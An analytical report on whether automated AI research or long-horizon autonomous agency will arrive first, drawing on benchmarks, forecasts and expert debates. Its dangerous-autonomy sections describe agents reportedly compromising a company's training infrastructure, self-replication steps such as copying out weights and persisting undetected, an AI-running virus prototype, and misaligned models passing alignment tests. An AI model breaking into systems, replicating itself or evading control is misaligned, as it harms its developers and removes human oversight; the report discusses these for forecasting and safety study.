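# Which arrives first: automated AI research or competent long-horizon autonomous agency

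## The two milestones and what it means for one to come first

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work that improves AI systems. Long-horizon autonomous agency is the ability to pursue a goal competently for weeks or months in an open environment, with unclear feedback and no human help. Leading AI companies are working towards both, and their systems already do part of each. Which will arrive first is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as reaching each milestone.

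*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". Good imagined a machine that surpassed people at everything, and the order in which such a machine gained its abilities would hardly matter. But present systems can be excellent at one kind of work and poor at another that looks no harder, so one milestone could arrive years before the other.

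### Automated AI research

Toner and colleagues define AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. They divide it roughly between two jobs. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs and collect data. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas should get computing power. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how its researchers use AI, describes how these tasks fit together. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations for it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and put the most successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest.

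A system that automates this work would take a question through all of those steps. Suppose the question is whether a model learns mathematics better when it sees easy problems before hard ones. The system would design a comparison, train small models both ways, and notice that an apparent gain came from test problems that had leaked into the training data. It would repeat the experiment without the leak, check that any remaining gain holds in a larger model, and deliver a change to the training recipe that the company uses for its next model.

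OpenAI has named two levels of progress toward automated AI research. The first, a "research intern", works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached this level. It wants the second, an "automated AI researcher", by March 2028. When OpenAI set out both goals in October 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) described the researcher as an AI that handles entire research projects autonomously. In 2026 the company described it more modestly, as a system that works "under human supervision". OpenAI could meet that goal while people still choose the directions and judge the results. This would be partial automation, since full automation means that people need do neither.

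Other scales put the last step in the same place. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level "AI collaborates", agents (AI systems that act over many steps with tools) do large chunks of work under close human direction. At "AI leads", they complete most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. Pistillo and colleagues also describe companies handing over the review of that work and the decisions about what to do next. Of the three, AI has so far taken over decisions the least. They count the handoff as complete when agents develop their own successors without human direction, execution, review or authorisation. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model for mathematics and search, has a five-level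 scale. Its top level differs from the one below only in that the AI picks its research objectives instead of working within objectives that people have set.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, proposes a different yardstick on the blog Planned Obsolescence: how much output a field would lose if all its people left. In every major sector of the economy the loss is still 100%, since tractors do not farm by themselves. Cotra names three points on the way down:

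- **Adequacy:** the loss first drops below 100%, so that machines alone make some progress, however slow.
- **Parity:** removing the AIs would slow the field more than removing the humans.
- **Supremacy:** removing the humans would increase output. Chess is already there, because a human partner adds nothing to a strong program except cost.

The two losses that parity compares need not add up to 100%, because people and AIs make each other more productive. A company that would lose 60% of its pace without its people and 80% without its AIs has passed parity. But it is still far from full automation, which by Cotra's definition requires that the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than 25%, a threshold she calls arbitrary. Another drawback of adequacy is that it may go unnoticed, since no company would hand its research to systems that can only just do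 it. Cotra guesses that AI research has not reached adequacy and that agents left to themselves would get stuck within weeks, though she would not be shocked to be wrong.

### Long-horizon autonomous agency

For example, a system that runs a small online shop for six months has to choose products, deal with suppliers, set prices, answer customers and keep the books. If sales fall in the third month, it has to work out for itself whether the cause is the season, the price or a fault on the payment page. A poor decision about stock may do no visible damage until weeks later, when there is no money for the next order. The system has shown competent long-horizon agency if the shop is solvent at the end, the customers have what they paid for, and no person had to step in.

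Length is only part of the difficulty. Toner and colleagues call a task "messy" when its specification is imprecise, it depends on a lot of context, it involves other people or a changing environment, or its success is hard to measure. The shop is messy in all of these ways. Much of AI research is messy too, particularly the work done by research scientists.

### Verifiable tasks, scaffolds and the time horizon

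Verifiable tasks are at the other extreme, because a program can check their results quickly and cheaply. For example, if the task is to make a piece of trading software run thirty times faster, a program can run the old and new versions, compare their outputs and time both. It can't determine whether the software was worth speeding up. Developers can train and test AI on verifiable tasks at low cost, so most measurements of AI ability concern them. The title of Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" stands for software engineering) indicates that size alone is no longer much of an obstacle on such tasks.

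What a model can do also depends on its scaffold, the software around it that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. A language model alone only produces text. The scaffold runs the commands in that text, returns the results to the model and can start more copies of it to work on parts of the job. Redwood Research expects that fairly simple improvements to scaffolds will make AI significantly more useful than the versions in wide public use. A claim that AI can or cannot work alone for a month is therefore about a model and its scaffold together.

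The most common measure of task difficulty is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, developed at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They timed skilled people on tasks that ranged from a few seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?) to many hours. They then had AI agents attempt each task several times, counted every attempt as a success or a failure, and fitted a logistic curve to the results:

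p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time that people take. The parameter h represents the agent's ability, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, doubling the task length always lowers the odds of success by the same factor, whether from one hour to two or from ten hours to twenty.

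Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. With a factor of five, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of 96 minutes, and β is about 0.86. The curve is symmetrical on the logarithmic scale, so the agent has a 20% chance of completing a 40-hour task, which is five times longer than its 50% horizon. For a task that takes a person a full working month, 167 hours, the formula gives about 7%. That last number is an extrapolation. The longest tasks in the original set took people about 30 hours, and METR warns on its current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

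The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third, so retrying doesn't help with those.

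METR's choice of tasks is the most serious limit on using its time horizons to judge which milestone comes first. The tasks are self-contained, well specified and automatically scored, and most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, even after accounting for task length. A model with a one-month horizon on this scale could still fail to run a shop for a month.

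### How the answer depends on the level

OpenAI's research intern needs very little long-horizon agency, because its tasks last days and are well defined, and a person decides what to do with the result. Partial automation of this kind can come long before any system runs a business unaided.

Fully automating AI research would mean running programmes that last for months, dealing with noisy results and choosing which questions to study. Toner and colleagues name three broad abilities as likely prerequisites for a high degree of automation: reliably completing tasks that take people several months, coping with messy tasks, and picking up new facts and skills along the way. Together these come close to a definition of long-horizon agency. If they are right, full automation cannot come before such agency, because a system that ran AI research by itself would already have it.

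Automated AI research could still come before competence in other fields. Some of the workshop's participants found it self-evident that an AI highly capable at AI research would succeed at many other things. Others expected it to fall well short without costly work to gather data and adapt the system to each new field. If the second group is right, a company could have a system that runs its research department but is unable to manage a shop.

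Research may also need less sustained effort from each agent than it seems to. An organisation can pursue a goal for years even if no member works on it for more than a few weeks. Cotra considers the possibility that tens of thousands of agents, writing notes to one another and producing a lot of bad code, might eventually push AI research forward a little. The dispute therefore depends partly on how far research can be divided into short pieces that agents can pass along. People who disagree about the order may also be setting the milestones at different levels. Cotra observes that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the time they forecast.

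### Dangerous autonomy, and capability without inclination

Dangerous autonomy is the ability to act against people's wishes with serious effect, or to keep operating when they want it stopped. It can require less skill than running a project well. An agent too incompetent to run a shop could still do real harm by emptying the shop's bank account in its first week. Breaking into a computer system may take hours, and the attempt either works or doesn't, so in that respect it is more like a verifiable task than like running a shop for six months. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure after discovering that its agents had compromised it. That was seven weeks before the company declared that it had an automated research intern, and people were still setting all its research priorities.

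Dangerous autonomy also comes in degrees. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish mere deviations from "bounded" loss of control, which could cause great damage but which people could still contain, perhaps at great cost, and "strict" loss of control, which people could not contain. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra 2026) describes a case near the far end of this range, in which a population of AI systems could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. In the Asterisk interview *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra calls this a fairly late milestone and expects weaker ones to be more directly relevant to policy.

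The question of which milestone comes first concerns what AI systems can do, which is separate from what they are inclined or permitted to do. Cotra makes this distinction when she says that, after supremacy, AI systems would find it trivial to take over the world "if they wanted to". Capability tests do not measure alignment, meaning whether a system pursues the goals its developers intend. A very capable system might never try to escape control, even though a less capable one might try and fail. Inclination is also harder to measure than capability. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish a company's production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Companies can also withhold decisions from agents that would make them well, or give them to agents that are not ready, so a record of who makes a company's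 decisions is only indirect evidence of what its AI could do.

### Three possible orders

In the research-first order, AI systems take over most or all of AI research before they can manage long, open-ended projects in other fields. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives some reasons to expect this: the work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. In the agency-first order, systems pursue goals unaided for months while people still steer AI research. The milestones arrive together if both depend on the same underlying skills, or if the lag between them is too short for anyone to act on. A three-month lag might give a laboratory enough time to act but be too short for a parliament. Dangerous autonomy could appear before automated research even if competent agency appears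 afterwards.

The order matters because it affects how much help and time people have when they first face systems that can act dangerously. If AI becomes useful for safety research before then, people will have a window of control in which they can use it to work on the problem. Toner and colleagues make the related point that a lag between automation inside AI companies and large effects outside them could leave time for policy. But automated research might also shorten the window by making dangerous systems arrive sooner. If dangerous autonomy comes first, people will have to deal with it largely through their own research, at something like the present pace. Even a long window would be hard to use. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra says that checking everything AIs do in safety research slows the work down, but that people who stop checking may give the AIs the power to take over.

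## Arguments for expecting one before the other

### Feedback

The usual argument for expecting research first begins with how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The method works best when a program can do the grading quickly and correctly. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, calls the general rule "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

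- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

Fitting eleven equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon meets all five conditions, but finding a healthier diet does not, because it takes years to learn whether a diet is good for people.

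A further premise is that AI research meets these conditions better than most long projects do, since a program can time a piece of code or score a small model within minutes. Another is that AI companies have unusual means and motives for automating their own work. They can record what their researchers do at a keyboard and train models to imitate it. They also pay researchers so much that an AI replacement could be worth using even if it were expensive to run. Daniel Paleka writes in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) that companies have little reason yet to automate anything else, except to raise or earn money. If these premises hold, AI systems should be able to do AI research well before they can run a shop well.

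But only some AI research is easy to check. Redwood Research points out that easy checking helps the company during training and also helps the agent during the job, because the agent can write its own tests, run them and fix whatever fails. A bad decision then does little lasting damage. On some tasks, the company can grade the work in training, but the agent can't check it as it goes. Redwood Research thinks that losing the agent's own checks hurts performance much more than then losing the company's grading as well.

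Few research tasks at AI companies have both a clear goal and a cheap test of success. Those that do include writing a faster version of an experiment from a precise specification, building a simple internal tool, and comparing prompts on a cheap benchmark. But finding out whether a new training method helps a large model may require an expensive run, and somebody has to judge which methods deserve one. Redwood Research believes this judgement is improving substantially more slowly than general skill at agentic work. It suggests that judgement comes mostly from pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, which may be advancing two or three times more slowly than AI overall.

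A shop's profit is also a score, but it takes months to arrive and depends partly on luck and the season, and nobody can open ten thousand real shops to train a model. A full-scale training run has similar drawbacks. The hardest parts of both milestones therefore lack good feedback for much the same reasons, and the argument supports a clear lead for research only in its engineering half. Even so, according to Redwood Research, much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast AI engineers with mediocre judgement could speed it up considerably while people supplied the ideas.

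### Tolerance of error

Research may also suit AI because successes can make up for failures. In *AI research is a max-performance domain* (2025), Wei argues that a researcher can be world-class by being very good at only one part of the job, and gives the example of a top AI researcher who would probably fail a basic coding interview. Early AI systems are likely to be brilliant at times and unreliable at others. A laboratory can keep their best result and discard the rest, but a surgeon or a shopkeeper can't discard their mistakes.

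An AI can be a productive researcher with a low success rate, but even a low rate of ruinous errors can make it too unreliable to run a shop. Suppose each of its research ideas has a 2% chance of working. If it tries a hundred independent ideas, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If an AI shopkeeper has a 2% chance each week of making a ruinous decision, its chance of getting through six months is 0.98^26, or about 59%.

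The first figure depends on recognising the idea that worked. Suppose about two in a hundred ideas are good, and a cheap experiment passes all the good ideas but also 5% of the bad ones. About two good ideas and five bad ones will pass, so fewer than a third of the apparent discoveries will be real. A more careful experiment could separate them but would cost more. The error-tolerance argument therefore needs checking to be both cheap and accurate, and it is weakest on the same tasks as the feedback argument.

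Wei's observation is also about people who work in organisations, where a researcher who can't pass a coding interview has colleagues who can code. A system that runs all of the research by itself has nobody to cover for its weaknesses, and some of its errors would be costly, such as a bug that spoils a large training run. Tolerance of error therefore does much more to make AI useful to researchers early than to help AI replace them.

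### The whole job of a researcher

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will automate a large share of ordinary work before it takes over research completely. They argue that people overestimate how much of a researcher's job is abstract reasoning. A researcher also has to use complicated software, work with other people, interpret images and other kinds of data, and keep a long project coherent. An AI that could do all of this could do most other jobs.

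Their main example is the medical scientist. They took 14 of the occupation's tasks from O*NET, a survey of what people do in different jobs, and judged that six required only abstract reasoning, including just one of the five most important. They then had a language model, GPT-4.5, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they required reasoning alone, complex computer use or physical presence, and the results were similar.

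The example fits AI research poorly because medical scientists handle toxic materials and prepare tissue samples, whereas AI researchers do nearly everything on a computer. Without the physical tasks, the argument depends on coordination, agency and coherence over long projects. These are part of an AI researcher's job, but Erdil and Barnett don't show how large a part, and their classification consists of guesses by two people and a language model.

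In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) apply the argument to work closer to AI research. They observe that an engineer has to work out what customers want when the customers can't specify it, keep code easy to maintain, and avoid early decisions that cause trouble later. Automatic graders are poor at judging any of these, so Erdil and his co-authors expect software engineering to be among the first white-collar jobs in which AI does many of the tasks, and among the last that it takes over entirely. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for this kind of work, so they have a commercial interest in the view that AI lacks better environments.

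Epoch AI also disputes the motive that Paleka attributes to AI companies. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. On these figures, the larger market is in ordinary work. But automating its own research improves an AI company's position in the race to build the next model, which automating accountancy does not. The economy-wide figures are little help in judging how strong that incentive is.

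Distinguishing tasks from jobs resolves much of the disagreement between the feedback argument and Epoch AI's argument, because AI can do a large part of the work in AI research long before it can do a researcher's whole job.

### Whether full automation requires long-horizon agency

Epoch AI's argument is about which abilities a job happens to need. A stricter version follows from the definitions alone. A system that ran AI research by itself for months would already have long-horizon agency within AI research, so full automation cannot come before that kind of agency. This argument does not apply to partial automation.

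Teams of agents might get around this requirement. Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that work seems to become easier to divide as it gets longer. Nobody could usefully split a one-hour debugging job between several people, because each step depends on the one before. A one-day job is still hard to split, a one-month job splits fairly well, and a company would never give a job of several years to one person. If long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. Some would manage and divide the work, others would carry out the pieces, and all of them would keep records so that none needed to remember the whole project.

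Cotra doubts that splitting long projects into smaller pieces will work completely. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people who don't know the whole plan to finish it might take two months. But she thinks the approach could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more thorough records than people do.

An engineer who helped build the program that became Google Docs is more sceptical in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*. Someone who finishes one part of a project has usually learned something about the rest, and perhaps enough small things to rethink the whole approach. An agent that loses its memory when its task ends can pass on only what it thought to write down. The engineer compares the first version of Google Docs with a later project at a company that analysed computer logs.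 Three people built the first version of Google Docs in about four months, and they could keep the entire system in their heads. The log analysis project took about 100 person-years. Halfway through, the company lost its largest customer. After months of discussion, its leaders decided that their real advantage was speed, a minor detail of the original product, and they spent several years rebuilding around it. The engineer thinks the habits that worked on the small project would often have been harmful on the large one.

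Second Thoughts sets the bar for fully automated software engineering at projects of 100 person-years, or 200,000 working hours. Cotra's suggestion would put it as low as 80 hours. The first figure is 2,500 times the second, a difference of a little over 11 doublings. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, the two bars are nearly four years apart, and if it doubles every seven months, more than six. The choice of bar for AI research therefore shifts the forecast by more than most estimates of the lag between the milestones.

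Automating AI research may require less long-horizon competence than general autonomous agency does. A reader with experience of language-model research replied to the essay that an average project takes three or four months and that even major ones rarely take more than nine. That reader thinks AI research is easier to automate than software engineering as a whole. If so, teams of agents could automate many research projects before they could manage a large product or a company for years. But a research programme also needs someone to choose between projects and notice when a whole line of work has failed.

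Automating AI research with a team of agents would still require long-horizon agency, but the team could have it even if no single agent did. If a thousand agents with managers and shared notes could run AI research for months without people, that would show that AI systems can carry out long projects before any one model is good at long tasks.

People could instead supply the missing judgement. In another post, *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, Paleka argues that it is a mistake to predict the pace of AI research from what AI can do alone. A company can train models to write code from instructions, run experiments, look for bugs and flag odd results. These tasks take up a lot of a researcher's time, and there is plenty of data to train on. Training models to have good ideas is much harder, because the evidence that an idea was good is sparse and arrives long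 afterwards. If people supplied the ideas and models did the other tasks, a company could speed up its research considerably without long-horizon agency. Full automation would still require long-horizon agency, but this matters less because partial automation could deliver much of the practical effect first.

### Staying on track

Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, doubts that present methods will reach either milestone. For Ruthenis, agency means staying on target across "long inferential distances". An agent might start with a familiar problem, such as adding a feature to a program. After hundreds of decisions, the problem is full of details that resemble nothing in the agent's training, and the agent has to keep making sensible choices. Ruthenis thinks that language models retrieve learned patterns and fit them to the problem, and that further training gives them more and longer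 patterns, which keep them on target for longer but never give them the general ability. Ruthenis also expects reinforcement learning to bring little improvement outside fields where results are easy to check.

One of the critics who responded to the argument online agreed that staying on track is the main thing AI still needs to learn, but believed that models had been getting better at it for years and that training in many varied environments would produce a general skill. Ruthenis expected some transfer of this kind, but thought that each extension of the horizon would take far more resources than the last. The critic also questioned whether learned patterns and real reasoning are as distinct as Ruthenis supposes, and noted that people don't stay on track forever either.

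Another critic argued that the problem is instead that any long project builds up its own facts, habits and constraints, which appear nowhere on the internet. A person absorbs them over weeks, while a model has to fit them into its context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. The critic's test is whether you could dismiss Alice in the middle of a task, hand her notes to Bob, and have him carry on smoothly. On this view, future models can probably do any task that passes the test, however long it is, but will struggle with the rest. Ruthenis replied that someone still has to decide what to put in the notes, and may not know what will matter later. Cotra's teams of agents face the same difficulty.

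Some of what Ruthenis wrote is now out of date. The essay described software agents that broke down once a program became complex, but agents have since completed software projects that would take people months. Ruthenis also made an exception for mathematics, saying that if AI solved it, the rest of the forecast might not hold. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so the forecast is in serious doubt by Ruthenis's own criterion. The claim about unclear feedback holds up better, because agents can discover their mistakes in both mathematics and well-tested software. If that claim is right, full automation of research and competent agency elsewhere depend on the same breakthrough and should arrive close together.

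### What happens after research is automated

Paleka and Tom Reed both think that AI research could be automated before other work, but they expect very different things to follow.

Paleka expects a slow take-off in AI research and a fast one in everything else. Every leading company is constantly trying to automate research, so they are unlikely to have overlooked an easy improvement, and progress should be fairly steady. Other occupations get less attention. Once research is automated, companies will turn to them with much better tools, so a teacher or novelist will experience a more sudden change than a researcher did. Paleka expects a year or two in which publicly available models perform well below their potential on work unrelated to AI research.

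Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that the second take-off won't be fast. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Reed's first premise is that AI gets good at what it can practise. The internet holds an enormous record of actual programming work, but only descriptions and advice for most other work, and reading about negotiations is poor practice for negotiating. An isolated system that improved its own test scores would seem to be getting good at everything, but would perform worse than expected as soon as it was used outside the data centre.

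Reed considers several ways automated researchers might overcome a lack of data. They might invent methods that learn more from less data, but this doesn't help if there is no relevant data. They might build simulations, but they would have no way to check them. Reed points to SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, where the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. For many kinds of work, the necessary facts don't exist yet, because customers reveal what they want only when someone offers it to them. Finally, automated researchers might build an AI that learns on the job as people do, but Reed argues that they couldn't tell which way of learning was best without a wide range of real problems to try it on.

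That last answer is the weakest. To be dangerous or useful, an AI needs a good way of learning, not necessarily the best one. An AI company also has plenty of messy problems of its own, such as managing large projects, negotiating with suppliers and dealing with customers. Reed concedes in a footnote that Anthropic can use its own coding, marketing and legal work in this way. Erdil and colleagues expect rich enough training environments to produce systems that learn from their successes and failures in the real world. Reed's case is more convincing for work that is far from anything an AI company does, such as designing military drones.

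Computing power could also slow the second take-off. Experiments need computers as well as ideas, and Erdil and Barnett ask how well one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, a fixed supply of one input limits what any amount of the other can achieve. In the standard model, if research labour has a share s in output, then unlimited labour raises output by a factor of at most

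(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

One estimate of σ for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. With that value and an equal share for each input, the limit is 2^(7/3), or about five. A fivefold gain would be large but would soon run out, and companies would then need more chips, which depend on factories and workers outside the AI industry. Nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, and a value of 1 or more would remove the limit.

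### Harm with few skills

The arguments so far concern competent agency, but there is also an argument that dangerous autonomy will arrive earlier. Reed notes that AI companies' safety frameworks used to track whether a model could replicate itself and adapt, and that in 2024 and 2025 the emphasis moved to AI research. This change makes sense if research ability is the main route to danger, but less so if a model can become dangerous with a much smaller set of skills.

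*RepliBench*, a set of tests for autonomous replication, divides that ability into four parts: obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), installing the model on other computers, and keeping it running for a long time. Several of these depend on skill with computer systems, which models gain when companies train them to write software, and none requires a talent for choosing research questions. Breaking into a system also meets most of Wei's conditions for easy training.

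Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the clearest example of shared training. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable" at computer security. The news report *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* adds that Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks. Its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, which a company would also want in an automated researcher. If this is typical, a company that automates research engineering will also build much of what dangerous autonomy requires, and its models may become skilled enough for dangerous autonomy before they are skilled enough to automate research.

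Persistence is the weak point. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that in the same tests the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks. Models have improved since April, but to stay in operation for months while people look for it, an AI has to pay for computers, avoid notice and adapt to opponents who change their methods. This requires long-horizon agency in a more hostile environment than any shop.

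Less capable systems might persist by spreading widely. Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter Import AI, describes an academic prototype of a computer virus that runs AI models on the machines it infects, so it doesn't need any company's servers. The shared-training argument is therefore strong for brief acts of serious harm and crude forms of persistence, but weaker for an AI that could survive a determined effort to remove it.

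### What each argument predicts

Nearly all of these arguments imply that AI should now be better at research engineering than at research judgement, but they differ on what should happen next.

| Claim | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI learns fastest where checking is cheap | Performance falls as checking gets harder, by similar amounts inside and outside AI research | Research judgement improves as fast as scored engineering |
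| Research forgives failure | Taking the best of many attempts yields real discoveries while the average attempt stays poor | Extra attempts mostly add false discoveries |
| A researcher's whole job needs general abilities | AI can do most computer-based jobs by the time it can run AI research alone | A company's AI runs its research but can't do ordinary office work |
| Long projects divide into short tasks | Teams of agents finish projects far longer than any one agent can | Teams fail at about the same length as single agents |
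| Language models can't stay on track | Both milestones stall where feedback is unclear, until someone finds a new method | Steady gains on long work that no program can score |
| Other work follows research quickly | Other fields lag, then catch up within a year or two of automated research | Other fields improve steadily throughout, or stay far behind afterwards |
| Other work needs real-world practice | AI improves in each field only after companies use it there | A model does well in an unfamiliar business with no such practice |
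| Software training builds dangerous skills | Hacking and replication skills rise along with coding skill | Coding improves while those skills stay flat |

Some of these predictions can't be tested yet. Paleka and Reed disagree about what happens after research is automated, and Epoch AI's argument can be properly tested only when a company tries to run its research without people. The other predictions concern systems that already exist. If AI's research judgement keeps improving while its performance on long projects outside research does not, it becomes more likely that automated research will arrive first. If the two improve and stall together, they probably depend on the same skills.

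## AI research tasks that a program can score

Most of the evidence on automated AI research comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Usually an agent gets some code and tries to improve a score that a program computes. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists about a dozen benchmarks and demonstrations of this type. Researchers can repeat these tests cheaply on each new model, so the results provide the most regular record of how fast AI is improving. But the tests cover only verifiable tasks, where AI will do best if the feedback argument is right.

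### One task step by step

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, consists of seven machine-learning engineering tasks. One of them starts with a working script that fine-tunes a language model, which means training an existing model a little further on new examples. The agent has to make the script finish sooner without changing the model that it produces. A competent attempt might go like this:

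1. The agent runs the original script to get a time to beat and a finished model for comparison.
2. It measures where the time goes, and finds that the processors sit idle while the script reads examples from disk.
3. It changes the script to load the next examples in advance, and runs it again.
4. It compares the new model with the first one. If they differ, the agent has changed more than the speed and has to find out why.
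5. It looks for the next cause of delay, and continues until its time runs out.

The agent starts with a working fine-tuning script and tries to make it faster, and a program times the final version. To score well, the agent has to understand unfamiliar code, guess what is slowing it down, test the guess and recover from mistakes. Research engineers spend much of their time on work like this. But the task sets the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the agent never has to decide whether faster fine-tuning is worth a day's work, or what to make of a result that two researchers would interpret differently.

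Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark for each RE-Bench task at the average score of people who had worked on it for seven to nine hours. An agent that passes has matched a typical expert's working day, which is easier than matching the best expert. In the first RE-Bench results, from late 2024, human experts gained much more from extra time than agents did. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents.

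Two years later, METR ran a pilot in which people used AI for a similar job (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the assignment was random, the difference is unlikely to come from better engineers preferring the newer model. The pilot used only one task, and it compared the models only with each other, so it can't show how much faster either makes people than working without AI.

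### Moving closer to real AI research

MLE-bench, which OpenAI also published in 2024, uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. The program can compare an agent with the human competitors by placing its entry on the original leaderboard. The best agent in OpenAI's first tests combined the model o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold from the company Weco. It earned at least a bronze medal in about 17% of the competitions.

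Later benchmarks are closer than Kaggle competitions to the research that improves language models. In PostTrainBench, an agent has a fixed amount of time to raise a small language model's scores on question-answering tests by training it further. AI companies do the same on a much larger scale with the models they release. In MLS-Bench, the agent has to devise an improvement to a machine-learning method, and a program compares the result with methods from human experts. The agent may edit only a small part of the code, so it has little opportunity to gain points by tuning everything else.

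The NanoGPT speedrun is an open contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible. By 2025, volunteers had cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three, so most of the easy improvements were gone. The company Prime Intellect then had AI agents search at large scale for better ways to train the model. Kirgis and colleagues report that these agents beat the company's human baseline.

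METR has its own version, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of its performance on the speedrun and information from Anthropic. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. Anthropic did not pay for the evaluation, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

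A program can also score some safety research. In one experiment, several agents worked in parallel on weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. Researchers use this as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents improved on the results of human researchers, who had limited time to work on the problem. This is some evidence that AI could help with safety before it can run research alone, at least where the stronger model's performance provides a score. On a real safety problem, people may have no correct answers to score against, which is why researchers study weak supervision.

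### A research agent that rewrites itself

In 2026, Weco used AI to improve its own research agent. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe the system, AIDE², as one loop inside another. In the inner loop, a research agent edits code to raise its score on a task. It stops when it has spent a fixed amount of money, and submits one solution. The system then scores that solution on private data that the agent never sees. With T tasks and a private score r on each, the agent's grade is the average:

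g = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best of them. The system runs the rewritten agent on the same tasks with the same budget, and keeps it only if its grade beats the current record. Because the budget is fixed, an agent can't improve its grade just by spending more.

The main run lasted eight days, with no human help. The system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the best grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs kept only two and four rewrites. These results fit the claim that research can progress even when most attempts fail. In the main run, 92 rewrites brought no improvement, but the grading was good enough to pick out the few that did.

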